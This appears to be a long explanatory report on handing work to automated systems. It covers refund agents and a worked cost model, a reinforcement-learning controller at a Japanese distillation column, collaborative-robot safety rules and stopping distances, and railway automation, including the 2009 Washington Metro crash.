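Bringing a crate to station 6 scores well on all four. A missing crate does limited harm, the robot works in a familiar building, a scanner can confirm that the right crate has arrived, and a wrong one can go back. A refund for a lamp is not very critical and fairly easy to reverse, but only partly verifiable. The shop can check in seconds that the agent paid the right sum, but it may need to have the lamp sent back to find out whether it was really broken.

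Uncertainty helps explain why railways routinely automate route setting but have been much slower to automate their response to disruption. Golightly and Dadashi point out that each disruption differs in its place, timing and cause, which makes a general solution hard to write. New information also arrives while controllers are working, so they may have to change the plan several times before normal service resumes.

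These properties affect how much freedom to give a system, as well as whether to use one. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are not critical and are easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, they would grant access only when the agent needs it and for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. The refund agent could then always look up orders, but would need fresh permission to change a customer's bank details.

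They also propose "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator divides the task until each part is checkable. For example, "resolve the complaint" would become "find the order", "assess the photograph" and "calculate the refund".

This advice is sensible for calculations, but Dekker and Woods's objection applies to it. Each division creates another point where the parts have to fit together. A customer may get a correct refund, returns label and apology in three messages that contradict one another, so a shop that divides a task this way still has to check the combined result.

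Delegation creates extra work, including setting up the arrangement and checking the results. Tomašev and colleagues argue that very simple tasks may not be worth delegating so carefully, and that using a person can be cheaper when a high-consequence task needs rigorous monitoring. Their framework is a proposal, and they report no trials of it.

### What people want to hand over

People may prefer to keep a task even when it is suitable for delegation. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) reports a survey about 100 activities, from assembling cars to breaking up with a partner. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each considered one activity and chose among four arrangements, scored from 1 to 4: a person alone, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with a person's help, and AI alone.

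Lubars and Tan collected 992 usable responses, 495 in which participants imagined doing the task themselves and 497 in which they imagined asking a qualified person to do it. In both versions, participants most often chose to have a person lead with help from AI. No task averaged 3.5 or more, the level Lubars and Tan counted as an overall preference for full automation. Scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0 and reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8, although participants thought the meeting carried the greater risk. Parents' enjoyment of reading to their children seems to explain the difference.

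Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust. Its correlation with trust in the machine's ability was 0.52 when participants imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking an expert. Its correlation with trust that the machine would protect their interests and share their values was 0.48 and 0.52, respectively. Participants were less willing to delegate tasks they thought required social skills (about −0.30 in both cases) or creativity (−0.22 and −0.29).

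None of the three measures of risk correlated significantly with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests. Criticality may still matter, because the survey measured what people would like, and a person may happily hand over a task that a careful employer would keep. The strong result for trust is partly to be expected, since a participant who has just agreed that the AI can do the task reliably has nearly answered the question about delegating it.

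Only four or five people rated each task in each version, and they often disagreed. All lived in the United States and answered in 2019, when few people had worked with a capable AI agent. The preference for human leadership may well have weakened since. The more lasting lesson for employers is that staff and customers may object to how tasks are divided between people and machines for reasons unrelated to error rates.

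### Working out the cost

The following example uses invented figures. A shop is deciding whether to have its clerks handle every complaint or to delegate complaints to an agent that escalates some of them to the clerks.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Cost of a clerk handling one case | $6.00 |
| p | Share of cases the clerk gets wrong | 2% |
| s | Cost of the system per case | $0.50 |
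| m | Cost of monitoring per case | $0.50 |
| e | Share of cases the system escalates | 30% |
| q | Share of the remaining cases the system gets wrong | 5% |
| c | Share of those errors that monitoring catches | 20% |
| L | Cost of an error that nobody catches | varies |

By hand, the expected cost of a case is the clerk's time plus the average cost of her errors:

h + pL

With delegation, the shop pays for the system and the monitoring on every case. It also pays for the clerk's time and errors on the escalated cases, and for the system's uncaught errors on the rest:

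s + m + e(h + pL) + (1 − e)q(1 − c)L

With these figures, a case costs 6 + 0.02L by hand and 2.80 + 0.034L delegated. If an error costs $50, that is $7.00 by hand and $4.50 delegated. If an error costs $500, it is $16.00 by hand and $19.80 delegated. The two costs are equal when L is

((1 − e)h − s − m) / ((1 − e)(q(1 − c) − p))

which comes to 3.20 / 0.014, or about $229.

When errors are cheap, the shop saves money by delegating, even though the clerk is more accurate than the system throughout. A comparison of accuracy alone would miss this saving because it would always favour her. The shop can also delegate only some of the complaints. If an error costs $50 in half of them and $500 in the other half, and the other figures are the same for both, the average case costs $11.50 by hand and $12.15 delegated. Delegating only the half with $50 errors lowers the average to $10.25.

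Better monitoring would change the answer more than a cheaper system could. If monitoring caught 60% of the system's errors, 2% of the cases it handles would still go wrong, the same as the clerk's rate. Delegation would then save $3.20 a case whatever an error costs, so the shop could spend up to that much more per case on monitoring before losing the advantage. The cost of monitoring depends partly on how many cases or systems one person can watch properly.

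The calculation assumes that escalated cases are no harder than average, which is unlikely if the system escalates the ones that are difficult for it. Suppose they cost $10 each for a clerk to handle and she gets 5% of them wrong. Her averages over all complaints are still $6 and 2%, so the other 70% must be easier, at about $4.29 each with an error rate of about 0.7%. The cost of handling every complaint by hand doesn't change, but the delegated cost rises to 4.00 + 0.043L.

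| | Error costs $50 | Error costs $500 | Costs are equal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $7.00 | $16.00 | – |
| Delegated, escalated cases average | $4.50 | $19.80 | $229 |
| Delegated, escalated cases harder | $6.15 | $25.50 | $87 |

Delegation now saves less work because the system is taking over the cases that took the clerk the least work. The system also makes uncaught errors in 4% of these cases, whereas the clerk would have got less than 1% of them wrong. A manager who compares that 4% with the clerk's overall error rate of 2% will underestimate how much worse the system does on these cases.

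However, escalating the hard cases should also make the system more accurate on the rest. If its error rate fell from 5% to 2%, the costs would be equal at about $323, which is better than in the original example. Whether selective escalation helps or hurts therefore depends on how much accuracy the system gains.

Expected cost is a poor guide where an error could injure someone, because there may be no acceptable figure for L. It also hides how errors cluster. A clerk who misunderstands the refund policy mishandles only her own cases, while a faulty update can affect every case the system handles until somebody notices. A shop might survive a thousand mistakes spread over a year but not a thousand in one morning.

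The shop can measure most of the other quantities in a trial if it records the clerks' time and errors separately for the cases the system escalates and the cases it would have kept. To do so, it has to give clerks a random sample of those easy cases. This costs a little more during the trial, but it is the only way to find out how well clerks would have handled them.

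## Handing over work in factories

Factory engineers limit what a robot arm can physically do before anyone works near it, and then find out how well it does the job within those limits. They can't judge it by letting it make mistakes around workers and counting the errors, as an online shop can with a refund agent, because one mistake could crush a hand.

### What factories delegate

Factories delegate five main kinds of work to machines: parts transport, assembly, inspection, scheduling and the control of continuous processes. The machines' autonomy varies a lot between them.

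The mobile robot that supplies station 6 has some freedom because it picks its own route. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm for work close to people, and it usually has less freedom. It might hold a lamp housing still while a worker screws in the switch. It mostly repeats movements that somebody taught it, and it decides little except when to slow down or stop for the worker.

Inspection systems make judgements, usually from images. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, uses image data to find abnormal products and uses drones to inspect its facilities, according to staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. People can often check such judgements one at a time, for example by picking up a lamp housing that a camera has rejected and looking for the fault themselves.

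Scheduling software, which sets the order in which jobs go through the machines, is harder to check. A planner may not notice that a schedule was poor because she has no better one to compare it with.

The World Economic Forum, which brings together large companies and governments, expects machines to take over much more work. Its *Explore the future of industrial work* divides tasks into human-led, human-with-machine and machine-led. Machine-led tasks reach 64% in production and 44% in supply chains, while people work with machines on 67% of maintenance tasks. The Forum's *New Human-Machine Collaboration Framework to Prepare Industrial Workforce for Intelligent Factories* (2026) introduced the wider framework, which maps more than 80 jobs.

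The 64% refers to a future state, so it is wrong to quote it as the share of production that machines run today. The Forum doesn't explain in its overview of the figures how it decided which tasks would become machine-led. The 64% is also a share of tasks rather than working hours, so a factory could hand over 64 of its 100 production tasks and still need most of its staff for the other 36.

### An AI that runs a distillation column

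ENEOS Materials has also handed over part of a continuous process. A distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Fluctuations in the column's liquid level reduce the product's quality, and using too much steam wastes energy. The plant's conventional controllers couldn't adjust two key valves well enough as the weather changed, so operators set them by hand and often had to step in when something disturbed the process.

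The automation company Yokogawa proposed handing control of the valves to a program it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The program uses reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns from a score that is higher for better results. According to a description quoted in Yokogawa (2022), the program's main advantage is that it needs only a limited number of learning trials, even with many sensors and valves to take into account.

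The two companies began work in August 2020 and handed over control in three steps:

1. The program learned on a simulation of the plant, where its mistakes cost nothing.
2. Engineers refined it using the plant's data and the staff's knowledge. The program proposed valve settings, and operators typed them into the control system themselves.
3. After safety checks, the program set the valves directly.

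The second step let the operators see what the program would do while every setting still went through them, but some of their doubts remained. When the program first ran the valves directly, for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask if they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

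In the same interview, the team's representatives said they had had "no worries at all", because the plant had separate safety equipment and they could always return to normal control. The operators evidently found this less reassuring. They also asked permission to stop the program, which suggests they weren't sure the decision was theirs.

After a maintenance shutdown, the program controlled the valves for most of a year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the program worked across a range of about 40°C in outside temperature and used 40% less steam than manual control, and that operators no longer made manual inputs. Yokogawa later described the program as a routine part of the plant's work.

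These accounts come from the seller and a satisfied customer. The steam figure compares the program with earlier manual operation, so other changes at the plant could have contributed to it. There is also some tension between the accounts. The 2023 announcement presents the model's ability to stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown as a strength, whereas the later article describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. It is unclear how much of the program's robustness came from the engineers who revised it.

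Yokogawa gives few details of what the operators did with the time they saved. Some learned from the program, which can move both valves at once and sometimes finds settings that people wouldn't. The program keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target. Staff were working on a better version and hoped that keeping the level within about 2% would reduce the operators' workload further, so the column presumably still takes up some of the operators' attention.

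The fallback was "normal control", which for this column meant experienced operators adjusting the valves by hand, because the conventional controllers couldn't do it. Masataka Masutani, a division director at ENEOS Materials, named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe challenges. If operators don't practice adjusting the valves, the plant could lose this fallback.

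### Handing over part of an assembly station

A robot arm requires different preparation because people work within its reach. Suppose the factory wants a cobot at station 6 to take lamp housings out of a crate and hold them while a worker fits the switch.

Risk assessment comes first. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. According to ISO's summary (2025), part 1 covers the robot as partly completed machinery, and part 2 covers its integration into a complete system. The same arm is much more dangerous holding a sheet of sharp metal than a plastic housing, so the firm that installs it has to assess the arm, the gripper, the crate, the table and the worker's movements together.

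The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out the steps of such an assessment. The manufacturer defines how people will use the machine and how they might foreseeably misuse it, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe any injury would be. It must then remove hazards through design where possible, protect people from those that remain, and warn them about any risks still left. At station 6, for example, the builder should round off the gripper's edges before considering a warning sign.

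When a cobot's arm touches someone, it matters a great deal whether the person can pull away. The machine-safety firm IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that clamps a hand from contact that only pushes, say, an upper arm aside. The builder might prevent clamping by making the gap between the housing and the table too large to trap a hand.

**Limits on speed, force and area** follow from the assessment. Part 2 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has separate clauses on restricting the space a robot can enter, limiting its motion, monitoring its speed and preventing it from trapping people. IBF Solutions lists three ways for a person and a robot to share work, which protect the person differently:

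- In **hand-guided control**, the person moves the arm.
- In **speed and separation monitoring**, sensors track the distance between them, and the robot slows or stops before she can reach it.
- In **power and force limiting**, the robot may touch her, but too gently to injure her.

The worker at station 6 has her hands on the housing while the arm holds it, so keeping her away from the arm won't work. The factory needs power and force limiting there. It could use separation monitoring on the other side of the arm, where people walk past.

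**Start-up under observation** tests whether the limits work. A cautious factory would first run the arm with nobody in reach, then trigger each protective function on purpose, and only then bring in the worker, with the arm at low speed and someone watching. The Machinery Regulation requires machine builders to enable users to test the safety functions, where applicable, and to supply the equipment and procedures needed for the tests.

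ISO has separate clauses for normal, protective and emergency stops of a robot arm. In practice, the arm makes a normal stop at the end of a job and a protective stop when a sensor detects a person too close. An emergency stop happens when somebody presses a button. The Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops only as a backup to other protection. A person whose hand is already under the gripper may not be able to reach the button.

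Restarting needs its own rule, because someone may have leaned into the machine to find out why it stopped. Under the Regulation, releasing an emergency stop button must permit a restart without causing one. Somebody normally has to restart the machine deliberately, although a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this is safe. The person at the controls must be able to make sure the danger zone is empty, or the machine must be unable to start while anyone is in it. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and allow people enough time to get out before it starts.

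The factory still has to decide who that person is. It might let the worker restart the arm after a dropped housing but require a technician to do it after a sensor fault. The phone calls at Yokkaichi are a good reason to decide this, and who may stop the machine, before the first shift.

### Calculating a safe distance

Where a robot has to stop before anyone reaches it, the builder can calculate how much distance it needs. The usual calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for collaborative robots whose content, IBF Solutions reports, is now part of ISO 10218-2. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

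v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, t_r is the time the system takes to react, t_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and d_s is the robot's braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the zone before the sensors detect it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

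Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while it moves towards her at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot moves while braking evenly | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
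| Allowance for reach | – | 0.20 |
| **Total before measurement margins** | | **1.09** |

The robot therefore has to start reacting when she is about 1.1 metres away, plus the margin for measurement errors. This distance assumes that the robot slows at a steady rate. If it kept its full speed until the last instant, it would cover 0.30 metres instead of 0.15, and the total would be 1.24 metres. A builder should use the robot's real stopping distance with its heaviest load, and take the margins from the 2025 standard.

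More than half of the distance comes from the person's own walking, so a fast reaction matters a lot. Every extra tenth of a second before the robot brakes adds 0.26 metres. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the robot stops in half the time, and the total distance falls to about 0.7 metres. A robot that slows as people approach can therefore let them come closer without stopping work each time.

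### Protection in place of trust

None of these calculations includes what the worker thinks of the robot. It has to stop at the same distance whether she believes it would never hit her or expects it to hit her any minute. Engineered protection replaces trust in the sense that her safety doesn't depend on her having the right opinion of the machine.

A worker beside a robot arm depends on the people who assessed the risks, set the limits and maintain the sensors, and their work protects her only from hazards they thought of. If the factory later gives the arm a sharper part to hold, the old force limit may no longer be safe.

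This kind of protection also has little to do with whether the robot does its work correctly. The arm could hand the worker the wrong housing all morning without exceeding any safety limit. To decide whether to check each part, the worker needs ordinary trust, based on how often the arm has been right.

At Yokkaichi, the safety equipment was also separate from the program, so the team could let the program try valve settings that nobody fully understood. As long as the safety equipment worked, the worst likely outcome was wasted steam or poor-quality butadiene.

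### What workers think of the machines

Workers may not want to work near a robot even when the factory has protected them from it. *Analysis and Modeling of Worker Trust in Automated Guided Vehicles* (2025) begins by noting that guided vehicles usually operate apart from workers, partly because people don't trust them. This separation can sustain the distrust, since workers who never share an aisle with a vehicle have little chance to learn how it behaves.

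Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb designed a questionnaire specifically for industrial robots in *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2016). They collected people's opinions, turned them into questions and tested these on participants who worked with three types of robot. The scale covers the robot's motion and pick-up speed, whether cooperation feels safe, and the reliability of the robot and its gripper. These questions suit an arm that repeats taught movements. The Yokkaichi operators worried about the program's decisions, and their system had no gripper, so the scale would miss much of their concern.

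In *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings* (2015), Sauppé and Mutlu studied collaborative robots at three manufacturing sites. Workers related to the robot as a social being and used its cues to understand what it was about to do, which helped them feel safe near it. Three sites are too few to show how common this is, but the findings suggest that a robot can meet every distance requirement and still make people nervous if they can't tell where it will move next.

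Moniz cites research from 2009 in which people were open to working with robots but preferred a remotely operated one to an autonomous humanoid, provided that the human's and the robot's tasks were clearly distinct. Because that research is old and concerned humanoids, it is weak evidence about a vehicle that carries screws. The experiment with the simulated pasteurisation plant is closer to process control.

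### What EU law will ask of autonomous machines

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It governs machines as products, so its duties fall mainly on the companies that make and sell them. Mobile machinery counts as autonomous under the Regulation if it has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions in its travel and work area without an operator's permanent involvement. The robot that supplies station 6 would normally meet this definition.

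Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with protection around the edge or be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that matter for safety. The risk assessment may require both. In a factory where robots and workers share an aisle, the robots must therefore be able to detect people.

The European Union also limits what a remote supervisor can do. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and alert her to danger. It may let her stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, but only while the machine's protective devices are working and she can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to run when the function is off.

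Suppose a fallen pallet blocks the robot and the supervisor is in an office across the yard. She can restart the robot from there if she can see the aisle on camera; otherwise, someone has to go and look. Even when she orders it to start, the robot must run its safety functions, so she can't tell it to ignore a person in the way. The Regulation doesn't limit how many machines she may supervise at once, so factories must make this decision themselves, and it is one of the most important staffing decisions.

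Machines whose behaviour changes as they learn must meet further requirements. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. Neither the machine nor an operator may change its settings in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Where software makes safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data about those decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The builder's risk assessment must include the changes in behaviour that the builder intends and can foresee.

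This still lets the robot learn many things that don't affect safety, such as that the north aisle is quicker before lunch, but it must not learn to save time by passing people more closely than its limits allow.

In July 2026, the European Union changed its rules so that machine builders will meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add corresponding safety requirements, which must apply by 2 August 2028. A company designing a learning robot for sale in 2027 therefore knows most of the mechanical rules it must follow, but not yet the final wording of the AI rules.

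### The jobs that result

The worker who used to push a trolley to station 6 may become a **cell supervisor**, who looks after a group of machines, clears blockages and decides when to restart. The Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is a good reason not to have her watch a screen for eight hours. She also needs enough time to deal with two machines stopping at once.

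A **robot teacher** shows the machine what to do. Moniz describes programming methods in which a person guides the arm through a movement by hand, or draws the movement with a digital pen for software to convert into a program. These methods make it practical to automate small batches, and they let an experienced assembler teach the robot without learning to program. The production team at Yokkaichi did something similar when it supplied data and helped to refine the valve settings. One member later held a workshop for younger colleagues, asked which other areas they would like the program to control, and got more suggestions than expected.

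The World Economic Forum (2026) expects front-line jobs to become more specialised and to require more knowledge. It illustrates this with two fictional workers, Dao and Meilin, who watch the same production system but have become experts in different parts of it. This seems plausible for a chemical plant, but less so for a supervisor who spends most of her shift moving pallets out of a robot's way and whose old assembly job may have required more skill. Which kind of job a factory creates depends partly on whether it gives supervisors the time and retraining to take on more skilled work.

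The **maintenance technician** often has the most dangerous of the new jobs, because she may have to work inside the guards with some of the protection switched off. When a machine must run in this state, the Machinery Regulation requires the mode she selects to disable all other modes, allow hazardous movements only while she keeps a control pressed, reduce the risk from those movements, and prevent her from triggering one by touching a sensor. If the builder can't provide all four, it must make the area safe in another way. Her mistakes can also endanger others, since the worker who returns to station 6 afterwards will assume that every sensor is working again.

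## Handing over train driving and signalling

When a factory robot's sensors fail, the robot stops and somebody walks over to it. Railways also rely on stopping, and the European Union Agency for Railways' *New form of teamwork* quotes the motto "A standing train is a safe train", pointing out that air traffic control has no equivalent. The motto holds for collisions but less well for passengers, who may be stuck in a tunnel beside a live rail and need someone to tell them what is happening and get them out.

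### How a railway divides the work

Four systems share the work of moving a train. Traffic management plans the service and changes the plan when trains run late. Signalling sets each train's route by moving the points and clearing the signals. Train protection enforces limits on speed and distance, and brakes the train if it exceeds them. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within those limits.

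*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), produced for the European Union's rail research partnership, Europe's Rail, describes how these systems fit together on main lines. Traffic management sends the train its timetable and a description of the route. ATO calculates the speeds that will keep the train to its timetable with the least energy, and recalculates them after a delay. The protection system separately checks the train's speed against the highest speed allowed at each point.

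Simple physics gives the main part of that limit. A train that brakes at a steady rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v. If the track ahead is clear for a distance d, the train must therefore stay below

√(2ad)

Suppose a train can brake at 0.8 m/s². With 250 metres of clear track ahead, it can travel at up to 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and still stop in time. With 100 metres, the limit is about 45 km/h. Real systems also allow for reaction time and slippery rails.

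As with the valve program at Yokkaichi, this separation lets ATO drive badly without causing a crash, provided the protection works. The protection needs a correct value for d. If it fails to detect a train standing on the track, it will allow a speed that ends in a collision, and ATO will drive at that speed.

### Setting routes automatically

Automatic route setting takes over much of a signaller's routine work. The software follows a plan that staff have entered and requests a route for each train. An interlocking, a separate safety system, sets the route only if it is safe. The software usually serves trains in the order they arrive, unless the plan includes a waiting time or lets one train pass another.

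If a late freight train reaches a junction a minute before an express, the software sends the freight train through first, and the express has to follow slowly behind it. The software usually can't predict this, because safety standards keep it separate from the system that holds data on current delays. The signaller has to spot the conflict and either switch off automatic control at that signal or edit the plan. If the data for a train are missing, its signal stays at stop until a person resolves the problem.

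The European Union Agency for Railways article concludes that route-setting systems could show their planned actions to signallers more clearly. Research on signallers and automatic route setting produced ten design principles, which Golightly and Dadashi apply to the railways of Great Britain. The principles require, among other things, that the software help the operator look ahead, be easy to redirect and include some protection against loss of skill. They also make the operator responsible for overall performance. It is hard to see how a signaller can accept that responsibility if she learns about a decision only when the signal changes.

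### The four Grades of Automation

The Grades of Automation describe who runs the train but don't cover signallers or planners. Railways usually divide the tasks as follows, although details vary between lines.

| Task | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Driver | Driver gives the command, ATO accelerates | ATO | ATO |
| Stopping | Driver | ATO | ATO | ATO |
| Doors | Driver, sometimes with other staff | Driver | Attendant on board, or automatic | Automatic |
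| Watching the track | Driver | Driver | Barriers and sensors | Barriers and sensors |
| Handling emergencies | Driver, with traffic control | Driver, with traffic control | Attendant, with the control room | Control room, and staff who travel to the train |

A railway that moves from GoA1 to GoA2 hands over the skill of driving. Moving from GoA2 to GoA3 hands over the job of looking out of the front window, so the railway needs equipment to keep people off the track or detect them there. For example, the *Rail Modernization Program* of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) would connect platform doors and obstacle sensors to the signalling. The last step, to GoA4, removes the only member of staff who is certain to be on the train when something goes wrong.

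### What changes for the driver at GoA2

Dressler and colleagues examined the first of these steps in detail. They rode the X52 Regina, an electric passenger train on the Iron Ore Line in northern Sweden, and recorded what the staff did. Drivers then checked the description of how the train operates today. The researchers combined these observations with published research to predict how each task would change under GoA2. Nobody has yet validated these predictions in operation.

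| Task | Driver's work at GoA1 | Expected change at GoA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling speed | Accelerates to an upper limit, coasts down to a lower one and accelerates again | ATO controls the speed |
| Stopping at stations | Brakes by hand | ATO brakes, and the driver intervenes if it performs poorly |
| Coping with slippery rails | Brakes earlier and accelerates more gently | ATO limits the braking force |
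| Closing the doors | Shares the task with the attendant | Driver closes them |
| Dealing with obstacles | Brakes and reports them to traffic control | Notices them while also watching ATO, then overrides it |

Automation removes the manual tasks a driver does between stations, but most of her other tasks remain. Before departure, she still tests the brakes, doors and radio, checks the fire extinguishers and walks the length of the train looking for leaks and loose equipment. She also talks to traffic control about delays and shuts the train down at the end of its run.

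She must also now monitor whether she or ATO is in control, whether ATO is behaving normally, and when the train is approaching a section where ATO may not drive. If she doesn't take over there, the emergency brake stops the train. Dressler and colleagues expect her to make fewer decisions overall but to carry more responsibility for the safety-critical ones, even though they also expect her to be bored and slower to react.

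The clearest transfer of work is from the attendant to the driver. On the X52, the attendant helps to close the doors, but under the European operating principles for ATO the driver closes them. The driver also has this task at GoA1 under those principles, so the change comes more from local Swedish practice than from automation. The task would not change on a railway whose drivers already close the doors.

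The attendant still watches the platform, which becomes more important because the driver will be paying more attention to her screens. The attendant may also be the first to notice jerky braking or a train that stops in the wrong place. Traffic controllers may have more work too, since those in a Dutch simulation from the same project reported a higher workload with ATO.

Dressler and colleagues recommend checking their predictions through expert workshops or field observations, and testing whether they apply outside Sweden. Until someone does this, the analysis is most useful as a list of questions for a railway to ask its own drivers.

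### Main lines and remote operation centres

Removing the driver is harder on a main line than on a metro. The Swedish drivers look out for animals, fallen branches and cars on level crossings. A metro can keep most such obstacles off the track with tunnels, fences and platform doors, but a driverless main-line train needs equipment to detect them.

A project called Sensors4Rail tested such equipment in Hamburg, Germany. Saager, Kruse and Naumann (2024) report in *Who is Responsible for What?* that the project put sensors and powerful computers on a test train of the S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway. The system was meant to detect obstacles on and beside the track and to work out the train's exact position using a digital map. Development took four years and testing took 15 months. The project tested whether a train could perceive its surroundings, which is only one part of running it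 without a driver.

When a train detects an obstacle, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Train operators in a remote operation centre monitor trains and drive them by remote control when the automation can't continue, replacing the driver as the fallback. One operator could cover several trains, and most of the saving in staff would have to come from this, because a centre with one operator per train would only move the driver's job off the train.

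Saager and colleagues worked through a simpler case in which a single autonomous train meets a damaged or blocked track. They listed the tasks and gave each participant a score for each one: 4 for being responsible, 3 for accountable, 2 for consulted and 1 for informed. The remote operator had the highest total, 16, in the phase that includes emergency braking and taking control of the train. These scores measure involvement rather than time, so a railway can't use them to decide how many trains to give each operator.

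The researchers also interviewed two experts, which is too few to validate the model, but the interviews exposed some practical problems. A former train driver said the operator would need the most important information a driver now gets from the cab, including the view to the front and sides, the weather and the condition of the rails. A traffic engineer raised the problem of evacuations and injuries on trains without staff, where remote control does little for an injured passenger who needs help getting off.

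### What passengers want

Passengers seem to share the engineer's concern. Dressler and colleagues surveyed European residents in five languages. They recruited some through social media and others from a commercial panel, whose members they paid €1.50 each. After removing incomplete and suspiciously timed responses, they had 519 participants from 23 countries. The average age was 37, 61% were men and almost half came from southern Europe, so the sample doesn't represent Europe as a whole.

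Participants read a description of each grade and chose the one they would find most acceptable for their own travel.

| Preferred grade | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| GoA1 | 10% |
| GoA2 | 36% |
| GoA3 | 47% |
| GoA4 | 7% |

Dressler and colleagues take the 7% as a sign of substantial resistance to unattended trains. But participants could choose only one grade, and somebody who prefers an attendant on board may still be willing to travel without one. On another question, 53% said they didn't mind whether a person or an autonomous system ran the train, 35% preferred a person and 12% preferred the autonomous system. Average support for introducing autonomous trains was 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey is therefore good evidence that these passengers like having staff on board, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse to use a GoA4 line.

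The researchers also looked for characteristics that predicted a preference for the higher grades, GoA3 and GoA4. They reported odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means the characteristic is associated with lower odds of preferring those grades.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supports introducing autonomous trains | 6.32 | 2.55–15.63 |
| Wants an operator on board | 0.59 | 0.44–0.80 |
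| General apprehension about autonomous trains | 0.65 | 0.48–0.88 |
| Worry about cyberattacks | 0.80 | 0.65–0.98 |
| Lives in northern rather than southern Europe | 0.31 | 0.14–0.69 |

The largest of these differences is not very informative, since people who support autonomous trains could be expected to prefer more automation. The regional difference is based on about 40 northern Europeans, who were also more likely than southern Europeans to support introducing autonomous trains. They may have wanted automation with a driver still in the cab, but the sample is too small to be sure.

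Dressler and colleagues describe cybersecurity as the predominant concern, yet the wish for staff on board had a higher average score (3.81 against 3.55). Participants who worried more about cyberattacks even had a slightly stronger intention to use autonomous trains. A railway that wants to reassure passengers would probably do better to start with how they will get help. Participants more willing to accept remote alternatives to onboard staff also supported autonomous trains more, although they rated communication through robots lowest.

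### How Washington withdrew its trust and rebuilt it

Washington's Metro had automatic driving from its opening in 1976. On 22 June 2009, a Red Line train in automatic mode ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the crash killed eight passengers and the operator of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital.

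Train detection had failed. Track circuits use an electrical signal to detect whether a train is on a section of track. Equipment at Fort Totten was producing a false signal that looked valid, so the system registered the section as empty. The speed command for the following train dropped to zero, then returned to 55 mph after 39 seconds. The trains collided less than a minute later. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed, which suggests that the operator had seen the train ahead and tried to stop.

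After two near-collisions in 2005, WMATA developed a better test for faulty track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. The NTSB blamed the crash on both the equipment and WMATA's failure to use this test, and listed the lack of a safety culture as a contributing cause.

The operator of the stationary train drove by hand because he didn't trust the automation to position his train correctly at platforms. His managers had taken him out of service three times in August 2008 for stopping manually in the wrong place. The rules required automatic mode in the rush hour, but he pointed to another rule that gave operators final responsibility for their passengers' safety. Driving by hand did not protect him in 2009, because trains under manual control depended on the same track circuits.

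After the crash, WMATA ordered all operators to drive by hand until it could be sure of the train control system. In *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026), WMATA's current chief executive, Randy Clarke, says the fault had nothing to do with automatic train operation (ATO), but that the crash "paralyzed" plans for further automation for years. *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (Trains, 2024) also reports that ATO was not at fault, and that it stayed off while WMATA dealt with other safety problems.

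From an engineer's point of view, then, WMATA turned off the wrong system. But manual driving kept operators more involved while the protection was in doubt. The people who had to vouch for ATO had also failed to maintain the track circuits, so passengers and politicians had little reason to believe them.

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, an outside regulator created after the crash, had to agree before ATO could return to passenger service on each line. It agreed for the Red Line in December 2024, for the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025 and for the remaining lines in time for a June start. Operators had to complete ATO training and, according to the commission's *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025), wore a badge sticker to prove it. They do the usual work of a GoA2 driver and, according to WTOP's *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines for the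 first time*, take over in bad weather or near track work.

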